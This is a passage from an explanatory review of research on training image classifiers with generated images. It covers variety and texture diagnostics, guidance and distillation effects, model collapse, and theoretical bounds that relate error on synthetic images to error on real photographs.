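Adamkiewicz and colleagues investigated what was wrong with the synthetic images by applying the same alterations to real and synthetic images, training classifiers on each, and comparing the gaps in accuracy. If texture is at fault, the gap should shrink when texture is removed and widen when most other information is removed.

One pair of tests separated shape from texture. A depth map, which another network estimates from the image, records only how far each point is from the camera, so it keeps shapes and layout but no colour or texture. For the opposite case, the team used a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Another pair of tests used filters that kept either the lowest fifth of the frequency range or the highest fifth. (The paper's description of the filters appears to swap the two.)

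The gap between training on real images and training on synthetic ones was much smaller for depth maps than for small patches, and smaller for low frequencies than for high ones. So the generators reproduce layout better than fine detail. The depth test may slightly overstate their performance, since the network that estimates depth could smooth out some errors in shape.

To measure variety, the team used two statistics called density and coverage. A network first turns each image into a list of features. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the features of the real images, $y_1,\dots,y_M$ those of the synthetic ones, and $r_i$ the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Then

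$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\|y_j-x_i\|\le r_i\big],\qquad
\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\min_j\|y_j-x_i\|\le r_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Density is high when synthetic images fall where real ones are crowded together. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one synthetic image close by. Suppose that 20 of 100 fox photographs are close-ups of the face, and a generator makes nothing but such close-ups. Its density may be high, but its coverage will be about 20% however many images it makes.

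Classifiers did better when coverage was high and density low. Many generators with poor results, like the one in the fox example, had high density and low coverage. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests that their images are less varied than photographs and also differ from them in kind.

Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic images fairly well, even where classifiers trained on the synthetic images did badly on photographs. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) similarly reports that classifiers trained on real data recognised hand-picked synthetic examples more reliably than matching real ones. An image can be a good example of its class and still add little to a training set that has hundreds like it.

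Prompting with detailed captions recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with class names. A language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators used these descriptions as prompts. Coverage rose and density fell. The accuracy gains came from layout and low frequencies. Accuracy on small patches and high frequencies hardly changed, so texture faults seem to have little to do with the prompt.

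### What the autoencoder loses

Some of the damage to fine detail occurs before any image is generated. Most current generators run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder does the compression, and its decoder turns the finished result back into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues isolated this step by passing real photographs through three autoencoders, with no generation in between, and training classifiers on the reconstructions. They tested on unaltered photographs, with filtered versions for the filtered tests:

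| Autoencoder | All frequencies | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| SDXL | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Flux | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier had only high frequencies, but by only 2 to 3 points when it had the whole image. A classifier trained on photographs with faulty fine detail can therefore be nearly as accurate as usual. This doesn't show that a classifier trained on intact photographs ignores fine detail.

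Nor does it show that fine detail is worthless. A classifier with only low frequencies reached 64.5%, which is 8.5 points below the one with whole photographs. The reconstructions gave about 70%, so they probably contained enough usable detail to make up most of that difference. (The filter also removed the middle frequencies, which may account for some of it.)

The autoencoder explains only a small part of the problem with synthetic images. Classifiers trained on Flux-dev images were 54 points less accurate than those trained on photographs, and the Flux autoencoder accounts for only about 2 points of that. The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux did almost equally well, although classifiers trained on the two generators' images differed by 26 points in accuracy. The diffusion model may damage fine detail further, and *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026)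 reports that networks easily tell real images from those of four modern generators. But given the autoencoder results, faulty texture is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline since 2022, and a lack of variety is a more likely one.

### Guidance and speed

Much of that variety disappears because of how people run the generators. Text-to-image models usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two:

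$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

At $w=1$ this is just the prediction with the prompt, which people call unguided generation. A larger $w$ gives clearer and more typical images with less variety. Another common technique, distillation, trains a "student" model to do in a few steps what the original does in dozens.

*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of both on 100 ImageNet classes, again with 500 images per class. The prompts were eight simple templates such as "a photo of a fox". A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs reached 77.1%.

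| Generator | Strong guidance | Guidance of 2 | No guidance | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.9% | 52.1% | | |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 18.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.1% | | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.6% | 34.8% | 45.1% | 17.1% |
| Z-Image | 17.6% | | 45.6% | 14.0% |

Without guidance, the three newer generators came within about five points of Stable Diffusion 2.1 but were still no better. Much of the apparent decline therefore depends on settings.

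Adamkiewicz and colleagues had chosen a guidance of 2 because it was low. In these results, classifiers trained on FLUX.2-klein images lost about 10 points of accuracy at that setting, while those trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images lost almost none, so using the same value for every generator may have put some newer ones at a disadvantage. The two studies used different classes, prompts and training recipes, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. At a guidance of 2, accuracy with Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 30.5% in one and 49.5% in the other.

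The harm from guidance comes mostly from the early steps. When Bartkowiak and colleagues applied guidance only in the first 10 of FLUX.2-klein's 50 steps, accuracy fell by 17.5 points, compared with 21.4 when they applied it throughout. When they started each image with the unguided original model and finished it with the fast student, accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 26.1% in the reverse order. Since a diffusion model sets the broad layout first and the texture last, these results suggest that variety of layout matters more here than texture quality.

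The same team used this to repair fast generators. They trained a small add-on that changes only the generator's first step, so that it lands where the original model, run without guidance, would be partway through. Classifier accuracy rose from 17.1% to 43.8% for FLUX.2-klein, which also became faster. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 34.2%. Without the add-on, increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 1,281 had made no difference.

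Generated images that score better on the usual quality measures can be worse for training classifiers. Classifiers trained on unguided images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were far better than those trained on strongly guided ones, even though strong guidance improved FID from 50.2 to 28.0 (lower is better) and raised the share of images that an ordinary ImageNet classifier recognised from 60% to 91%.

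Across 186 sets of synthetic images, recall predicted classifier accuracy best. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to a synthetic one. What counts as close depends on the spacing of the synthetic images, so very few real images qualify if the synthetic ones are bunched together. Within each family of generators, recall had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, compared with only 0.30 for coverage, measured with the same features. The share of an image's power at high frequencies had a correlation of 0.01, but it measures the amount of fine detail and not whether that detail is right, so this result does not rule out texture faults. Many of the 186 sets came from neighbouring settings of the same few generators, so they are not fully independent.

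Generated images are also less varied than photographs by other measures, though the size of the gap depends on the generator. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) scored the variety of images within ImageNet classes at 54.2 for photographs, 50.0 for the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 and 17.0 for BigGAN, an older adversarial network. The gap grew with the number of images.

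Newer generators do have an advantage when the prompts supply the variety. Bartkowiak and colleagues obtained 63.0% from unguided FLUX.2-klein and 57.3% from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance of 2 when they used captions of real training photographs as prompts. FLUX.2-klein fell to 42.9% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 50.2% when the prompts were descriptions that a language model wrote without looking at any photographs. The captions include details from real photographs of each class, such as settings, viewpoints and other objects, but anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly.

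### How many synthetic images replace a photograph

Synthetic images can also supplement photographs instead of replacing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained generators from scratch on the same photographs as the classifier, so the generators had no outside information. They then compared the benefit of adding synthetic images with that of adding more photographs. For 100 ImageNet classes, the numbers that gave equal accuracy roughly followed

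$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\approx 0.94^{\,n_{\text{base}}/13{,}000}\left(37.84^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}}-1\right),$$

where $n_{\text{base}}$ is the number of photographs at the start, and $n_{\text{syn}}$ and $n_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of images added. Starting from 26,000 photographs, another 6,500 are worth about 34,000 synthetic images, and another 13,000 are worth about 118,000. The formula is only a curve fitted to experiments, but it shows how quickly the benefit of more synthetic images runs out. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. On a measure of how widely features spread within each class, photographs scored 2.09 and the synthetic images 1.17.

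Images from Stable Diffusion 3, prompted with varied captions, were more useful for training. By the corresponding formula, about 17,600 of them replace the 13,000 photographs. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on an enormous outside collection, which helps only if that collection includes the right subject. When Wang and colleagues prompted it for microscope images of specific blood cell types, the results looked nothing like the real ones. A generator trained on the real blood-cell images raised classification accuracy from 97.8% to 98.6%.

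Such a generator has no information beyond the photographs the classifier already has, so it is perhaps surprising that it helps at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that generators have built-in tendencies that help them learn general features, such as the shape of a horse, from few examples. The synthetic images would then pass these features on to the classifier.

Adding generated images to a training set that already has plenty of photographs brings a benefit that is small or limited to unusual test images. When Bartkowiak and colleagues added 1.28 million images from the repaired FLUX.2-klein to the full ImageNet training set, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 76.5% on ordinary photographs but rose from 24.4% to 27.7% on sketches.

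### Images made from the features of real photographs

In one experiment, classifiers trained only on synthetic images did better than a classifier trained on photographs. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) used ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen passed each photograph through DINOv2, a network that summarises an image as 768 numbers, and trained a diffusion model to generate images from these summaries. They then gave the model the summaries of the training photographs and trained a ResNet-50 classifier on the images it produced.

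| Training images for the classifier | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 77.3% |
| Synthetic, from class labels only (best result at any size) | 68.5% |
| Synthetic, from DINOv2 summaries, as many as the photographs | 69.4% |
| Synthetic, from DINOv2 summaries, four times as many | 79.3% |
| Photographs, with Mixup | 81.6% |
| Photographs plus twice as many synthetic images from DINOv2 summaries | 82.2% |

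Classifiers trained on synthetic images scored about eight points lower than those trained on the same number of photographs. They scored higher when trained on three times as many images.

These synthetic images also contain much more information from real photographs than the phrase "trained only on synthetic images" suggests. For each of the 130,000 training photographs, the generator received a DINOv2 summary of 768 numbers, which describes the photograph in far more detail than a label naming one of 100 classes. The summary is less than half a percent of the size of a 256-by-256 colour image, which has roughly 197,000 values, but DINOv2 has learned to put useful content into those 768 numbers. The four-times set therefore consists of four new versions of every training photograph, and its variety of subjects, poses and settings comes largely from those photographs.

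The method is closer to data augmentation, which makes altered copies of training images, than to generation from a class name. Mixup, an ordinary augmentation method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels, gave 81.6%, more than the best purely synthetic set. Longer training may also favour the larger synthetic sets in the comparison with plain photographs. If the number of passes was the same, the classifier took four times as many steps on the largest set as on the photographs. In experiments by Bartkowiak and colleagues, longer training alone raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on photographs from 77.1% to 78.8%.

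The encoder also brings in information from outside the target dataset. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a setting where only the target dataset is available, but DINOv2 had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs. Its successor DINOv3, which gave similar results, was trained on about 1.7 billion. Through the summaries, the generator can use what the encoder learned from those collections about which differences between images matter.

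The fine detail probably comes more from the diffusion model than from the encoder. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, describe research that used DINOv2 as a teacher for diffusion models. DINOv2 sped up early training but later hindered it, because it could not supply the high-frequency detail that the models still had to learn. If the same is true here, the summaries mainly provide content and layout, and the diffusion model adds texture it learned from the 130,000 photographs.

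Karthikeyan and colleagues mention privacy as one reason to use synthetic data, but they did not check whether their images were near-copies of the photographs they were made from. Generating images from summaries of photographs that the diffusion model had not trained on would help separate the encoder's contribution from anything the diffusion model had memorised.

### Training on a model's own images

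As synthetic images spread online, new generators will increasingly train on the output of older ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when successive generations train on more and more synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this repeated training gradually distorts the learned distribution and erases rare cases.

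Chance alone can make rare kinds of images disappear. Suppose each model trains on 100 images from the previous one and reproduces the mix in its training set exactly. A kind of image that makes up 1% of the real data has a 37% chance of being absent from the first set of 100, and once a set lacks it, no later model will produce it.

Fresh photographs counteract this. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, consider training sets in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the images comes from the previous model and the rest are new real images. If a group has a true share $r$ and the previous model gives it a share $g$, its expected share in the next training set is

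$$r+\alpha\,(g-r).$$

When half the training images are real, a group that has slipped from 5% to 3% makes up 4% of the next training set on average. But each new model can also add its own error. If every model lowers the group's share by a further $\delta$, the total shortfall settles at $\delta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of training images that are generated. The shortfall is $2\delta$ when half the images are real and $10\delta$ when only a tenth are. This simple calculation fits the warning in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough.

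Counting how many images belong to a rare group can hide the group's decline. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly retrained small generators on Fashion-MNIST, in a setup that allowed for random changes to the synthetic images between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The bag count stayed high because images from other classes had changed enough for the classifier to label them as bags.

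Several researchers have replied that collapse is avoidable. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the error can stay within a fixed limit if each generation adds its synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that stability depends on the quality of the first model and on how the size of the training set changes.

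Keeping old data did not always prevent collapse. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), Stable Diffusion models repeatedly fine-tuned on generated images got steadily worse, even when all the earlier generated images stayed in the training set. Guidance strength affected the speed of collapse more than any other factor. A setting that slightly reduces the variety of images in one round can reduce it again in every later round.

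Less variety in the training images also makes a model more likely to copy them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the entropy of the training data, a measure of its variety, fell over repeated rounds of training, and that the diffusion models shifted from producing new images to reproducing their training images. Choosing training images to keep the entropy high slowed this shift and improved the quality of the generated images.

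## When training on synthetic images is guaranteed to work on real ones

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures recognised nearly all new images from that generator but failed on most photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk work out when good results on synthetic images guarantee good results on real ones. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and assume that the probability $\eta(x)$ that image $x$ has label 1 is the same whether a camera or a generator made the image.

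This assumption can fail. For example, a generator prompted for a crane may draw a building site when the user wanted a bird. Even if every label is right, the synthetic and real collections can contain different images, which is the problem the theory addresses.

### Older bounds on the real error

Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ the distribution of synthetic ones, and let $\text{err}_P(h)$ and $\text{err}_Q(h)$ be the shares of each that classifier $h$ gets wrong. One measure of the domain gap is the total variation distance,

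$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of images $A$. If 30% of real fox pictures show snow but only 10% of synthetic ones do, the distance is at least 0.2. If no image can come from both distributions, it is 1. When the labels follow the same rule,

$$\text{err}_P(h)\le\text{err}_Q(h)+\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proved a slightly looser version of the bound, and *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) uses the one above. With a synthetic error of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the real error can't exceed 12%.

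Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it includes differences that no classifier under consideration would respond to. They therefore restrict the distance to a family $H$ of classifiers, such as all the networks with a given design:

$$\text{err}_P(h)\le\text{err}_Q(h)+\sup_{g,g'\in H}\big|P(g\ne g')-Q(g\ne g')\big|+\lambda .$$

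The middle term compares how often two classifiers in the family disagree on real images and on synthetic ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total of real and synthetic error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

One can estimate this kind of distance by training a detector to tell real images from synthetic ones. If the best detector in the relevant family misclassifies a fraction $e$ of an equal mix of the two, the distance is $1-2e$. A family of very simple detectors may do little better than guessing, which gives a small distance and a useful bound. But if a large network is right 99% of the time, the distance is 0.98 and the bound is useless.

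### Full coverage

Odunlami and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which the synthetic distribution covers all, part, or none of the real distribution. Full coverage means that any set of images with zero probability under $Q$ also has zero probability under $P$. This is much stricter than the coverage statistic in the previous section, which requires only that a synthetic image lie close to a real one.

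In general, $P$ splits into two parts,

$$P=P^a+P^s,$$

where $Q$ covers $P^a$, and $P^s$ lies in a region $M_s$ to which $Q$ gives zero probability. Under full coverage $P^s=0$, and if the generator misses everything $P^a=0$.

With full coverage, one can define the density ratio $w(x)$, which measures how many times as common image $x$ is among real images as among synthetic ones. Suppose it never exceeds $K$. For any non-negative quantity $g(x)$,

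$$\mathbb{E}_P[g(x)]=\mathbb{E}_Q[w(x)\,g(x)]\le K\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g(x)].$$

Let $g$ be the excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. If bears in snowstorms make up 10% of real pictures and 1% of synthetic ones, a ratio of 10, and no other kind of image has a higher ratio, then a classifier with 0.5% excess error on synthetic images has at most 5% on real ones.

The positive theorem of Odunlami and colleagues adds the effect of a finite training set. For a network that minimises its error on $n$ synthetic images, their proof gives, with high probability,

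$$\text{excess error on real images}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{K\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\Big)} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in the family is from the true label probabilities on synthetic images, and $C$ depends mainly on how flexible the family is. The bound shrinks with $n$ at the same rate as it would for real training images. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, a ratio of 4 requires 16 times as many images for the same bound.

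The theorem also covers ratios that are unbounded but rarely large, though its bound then shrinks more slowly as the number of images grows. For example, if the average of $w^2$ over synthetic images is finite, halving the bound takes 256 times as many images, compared with 16 times when the ratio is bounded.

Nobody can check full coverage for a real generator. Some older generators turn a short list of random numbers into an image, so their images probably occupy fewer dimensions than real images, which would make coverage fail. Diffusion models may give every possible image some probability. That would satisfy the definition, but it is of little practical use if a typical photograph has such a low probability that $K$ is enormous.

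Learning can also transfer under conditions other than a bounded ratio. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, use an exponent to describe how poorly the training distribution covers the test distribution locally. Depending on the exponent's value, labelled examples from the test distribution may add little or improve classification greatly.

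### Where the generator has no images

If the generator misses a region $M_s$ of the real distribution, a classifier can do anything there without affecting its error on synthetic images. Suppose a classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, $y^*$, everywhere except in $M_s$, where it always picks the less likely label. The two have the same error on synthetic images, because those images almost never fall in $M_s$.

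Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can approximate this perverse classifier. If the two disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real images and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of synthetic ones, the network's error on synthetic images is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and its error on the real images the generator misses is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst possible. If labels are certain and the generator misses 20% of real images, for example, the network can be almost perfect on synthetic images and wrong on nearly 20% of real ones. If the generator misses every real image, the network can be wrong on nearly all of them. Neither more synthetic images nor a synthetic validation set can reveal the problem.

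This can happen even when every real image has a synthetic one right beside it. Take "images" with a single pixel, whose grey value runs from 0 to 1. Real images have the values 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, all equally common, and synthetic images have the values 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. An image counts as bright if its value is at least 0.5. Around the boundary, a sensible and a perverse classifier give these labels:

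| Grey value | Source | True label | Sensible classifier | Perverse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | synthetic | dark | dark | dark |
| 0.48 | real | dark | dark | bright |
| 0.49 | synthetic | dark | dark | dark |
| 0.50 | real | bright | bright | dark |
| 0.51 | synthetic | bright | bright | bright |
| 0.52 | real | bright | bright | dark |

Both classifiers are perfect on synthetic images. On real ones, the sensible classifier is also perfect and the perverse one is always wrong.

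The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance one has to move the images of one to turn them into the other, using the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing real images with synthetic ones. In the example it is 0.01, since each synthetic value needs to move by only one hundredth. With points ten times as dense it would be 0.001, and the perverse classifier would still get every real image wrong. The total variation distance stays at 1 throughout.

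*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) had already used interleaved points to prove a result that is stronger in one respect. The proof allows the true labels to follow any pattern, however unnatural. Imagine two worlds with the same images and the same labels on the synthetic ones, but opposite labels on the real ones. Each world satisfies the assumption that real and synthetic images share a labelling rule, because no image is both. A learning algorithm given labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones receives the same data in either world. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on real images in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

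Flexible networks can therefore fail on real images for two separate reasons, and a guarantee has to exclude both. The network's prediction may change between neighbouring images that have the same true label, or the true label may change without anything in the synthetic data indicating it.

### Limiting how fast the answer can change

Odunlami and colleagues exclude both by limiting how steep the network and the labelling rule can be. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score, which is positive if it chooses label 1 and negative otherwise, and let $f^*(x)=\log\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$ be the score of a network that knew the true label probabilities. Suppose that moving an image by a distance $d$ changes $f$ by at most $L_f d$ and $f^*$ by at most $L^*d$. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.) Every synthetic image $x$ that the network classifies as $y^*$ does then vouches for all images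 within the radius

$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

Neither score has room to cross zero inside that radius, so the network's answer and the best answer both stay the same. It follows that

$$\text{err}_P(h)-\text{err}_P(y^*)\le P(\text{a real image lies outside every such radius}).$$

If a synthetic image scores 2 on both functions and neither function can change by more than 100 per unit of grey value, the image's radius is 0.02. In the one-pixel example, this radius includes the real images on either side.

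A slope limit alone doesn't exclude every perverse classifier, so the guarantee also requires confident scores. With the same limit of 100, a network can still switch its answer within 0.01 of a synthetic image, but only if its score at that image is at most 1, which corresponds to a probability of at most 73% for its chosen label.

This combination is hard to achieve with photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If a real image and its nearest synthetic neighbour typically differ by 0.1 in each value, the distance between them is about 39. A synthetic image with a score of 5 covers a real image at that distance only if the network's slope is below 0.13. Ordinary image networks are usually much steeper, since tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can change the label they assign. The true slope $L^*$ is also unknown.

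Slope limits make the Wasserstein distance useful again. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, give a short proof for any training error that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Turning the synthetic collection into the real one moves each image by $W_1$ on average, so it changes the average training error by at most $L\,W_1$. The argument doesn't apply directly to the share of wrong labels, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a class boundary. Odunlami and colleagues get round this by bounding a smooth error first, and reach

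$$\text{excess error on real images}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\varepsilon+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}+L\,W_1(P,Q)} ,$$

where $L$ combines the slopes of the network and the label probabilities. Lowering $L$ shrinks the last term, but it also makes the network less flexible and raises $\varepsilon$, so the tightest limit isn't the best one. They recommend the bound based on radii because this one is very pessimistic.

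*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for training sets that mix real and synthetic images, under a similar slope limit. Adding synthetic images makes the result depend less on which real images are in the training set, but it also pulls the classifier towards the wrong distribution. The bound therefore falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows, and experiments on CIFAR-10 and brain scans showed the same pattern.

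A smaller Wasserstein distance doesn't always mean better training data in practice. Abeykoon and colleagues compared two generators on tables of measurements. The generator with consistently smaller distances did not reliably lead to better classifiers, and simple oversampling of the rare classes often did as well.

### Discs and rings

Odunlami and colleagues first tested their theory on points in a plane, where they could control the coverage. In one experiment, the real points came from a ring and the synthetic ones from a disc that contained it. They trained 100 small networks on each kind of data at every sample size and tested them on the ring. Both groups approached the lowest possible error at similar speeds, though the synthetic group was perhaps slightly slower. Results varied much more between synthetic runs when training sets were small, because sometimes only a few of the points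 fell in the ring. The researchers therefore advise using many more images when training on synthetic data than when training on real data.

Another experiment started with identical real and synthetic discs and moved the synthetic one away. When it moved across the class boundary, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error rose almost in a single step to the level of guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, some runs still had the lowest possible error while others did no better than guessing. When the disc moved along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data. The median error remained well below guessing even after the discs stopped overlapping, though individual runs varied widely.

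So two generators that both miss the real distribution completely can still differ greatly in how useful their output is for training. The outcome depends on whether the learned boundary happens to be right when extended into the empty region. To show that the worst case was also possible, the team added real points with inverted labels to the synthetic training set. The resulting network came within 0.17 percentage points of the lowest possible error on synthetic data and within 0.16 points of the highest possible error on real data.

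### Bears and big cats

For a realistic test, the same team recreated eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, each with 1,300 photographs. A vision-language model described each photograph, and image generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated all 10,400 photographs, while HunyuanImage 3.0, which was slower to run, recreated 1,000. Together, the four generators made 32,200 synthetic images.

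Because the real and synthetic images matched in content, a detector could not rely much on what they showed. It still told them apart almost perfectly, though not in every case. The detector was built on V-JEPA, a large network pretrained on data that did not include ImageNet.

In theory, a generator misses the real distribution entirely if and only if a perfect detector exists. Testing an actual detector on a finite number of images can suggest that the generator does so, but can't prove it. If the detector made no mistakes on 2,000 images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. A few mistakes wouldn't prove that the distributions overlap either, because a better detector might avoid them. Whether the overlap is zero or just very small may not matter much in practice. If the generator covers the photographs but almost never produces anything like them, detection is still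 nearly perfect and the density ratio is too large for a useful guarantee.

Generated images can be easy to detect even when they don't look very different from real ones. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that a perfect detector exists whenever real and generated images lie on low-dimensional surfaces that don't line up exactly, however close those surfaces are. When they trained a detector against an adversarial network whose samples were already good, it sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

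Odunlami and colleagues then built a perverse image classifier by training on correctly labelled synthetic images and photographs with inverted labels. It had an error rate of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. By the total variation bound, a gap of almost 99 points means the two distributions barely overlap, apart from sampling error. This result isn't independent of the detector result, because anyone who knows an image's true label can use the perverse classifier as a detector. The classifier is nearly always right on synthetic images and nearly always wrong on photographs.

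Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a network, because the team needed labelled photographs to create it. The experiment shows only that a network can pass every synthetic test and still be this bad on photographs.

### What ordinary training finds

To see what usually happens, the team trained 90 networks on synthetic images alone. The networks came from 14 families, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and multi-layer perceptrons, with depth, width and other settings chosen at random. Networks with lower error on new synthetic images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a linear fit on synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error ($r^2 = 0.92$).

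A high correlation doesn't mean the two errors are similar. If the real error were always 20 points plus twice the synthetic error, $r^2$ would be 1, but a network with 5% synthetic error would get 30% of photographs wrong. The correlation also holds only among networks trained on the same generator's images. In the experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the classifier trained on SDXL-Turbo had the highest accuracy on its own generator's images and nearly the lowest on photographs. Synthetic error is therefore a poor way to choose a generator, though it may help in choosing an architecture.

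The data alone can't explain why ordinary networks do so much better than the worst case, because the perverse classifier fits the synthetic images just as well. The explanation must involve the networks and how they are trained, and Odunlami and colleagues leave it as an open question. Part of it may be that many differences between real and synthetic images have nothing to do with the label. If every synthetic image had one black corner pixel and every photograph a white one, the distributions would not overlap at all, but a classifier that didn't use that pixel would be unaffected. To behave perversely, a network has to learn to detect photographs and then reverse its prediction, and purely synthetic training doesn't reward that.

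If this is right, the differences that ordinary classifiers respond to should be a better guide than total variation. An experiment by Kua and Song gives some support for this. They trained four kinds of generator on each of six image collections, added the generated images to the real ones, and trained four kinds of classifier on the mixture. For each generator, they recorded the largest gap between any classifier's error on real test images and its error on synthetic ones. This gap can't exceed the total variation distance and may be far below it, but it reflects mistakes that ordinary classifiers make.

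Generators with larger gaps tended to improve accuracy less on five of the six collections. On the sixth, Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were too similar to rank the generators. The size of the gap did not predict how much accuracy improved, which also depended on how much room the classifier had to improve. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most accurate architecture gained least. Ordinary augmentation of the real photographs achieved most of the largest gains without any generator.

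Testing a classifier on labelled photographs gives a more direct guarantee. With 1,000 randomly chosen photographs that were not used to train or select the classifier, its measured error will be within about 3 percentage points of its true error 95% of the time. This holds regardless of how the generator works or how steep the network is, as long as the test photographs come from the same distribution as the images people will use the classifier on.

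## Training on images that depict nothing

Text-prompted generators are meant to draw the objects named in the prompt. Researchers have also trained networks on random shapes, fractals and plain noise, and the networks still became useful for photographs or handwritten digits. A fractal contains no information about what a cat looks like, so a network trained on fractals has to get that information from another source.

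### Images from short programs

A procedural image is made by a simple program with random settings, without a camera or a trained generator. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds. The simplest is noise whose spectrum falls with frequency, as it does in photographs. The program adds up waves of all frequencies, making the finer waves weaker and shifting each wave by a random amount. The pixels then covary roughly as they do in photographs, but the image has no outlines. More elaborate versions also imitate the colours of photographs and their mix of smooth areas and occasional strong edges.

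A program makes "dead leaves" images by dropping squares, circles or triangles of random size onto a canvas until they cover it, so the images contain outlines. Another kind of image comes from StyleGAN, an adversarial network that is normally trained to imitate photographs. The team left it untrained and chose its random weights so that its images contained edges in many directions.

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, draw fractals by moving a point around the plane. At each step, the program picks one of two to eight rules at random, applies it,

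$$x_{t+1}=A_i\,x_t+b_i,$$

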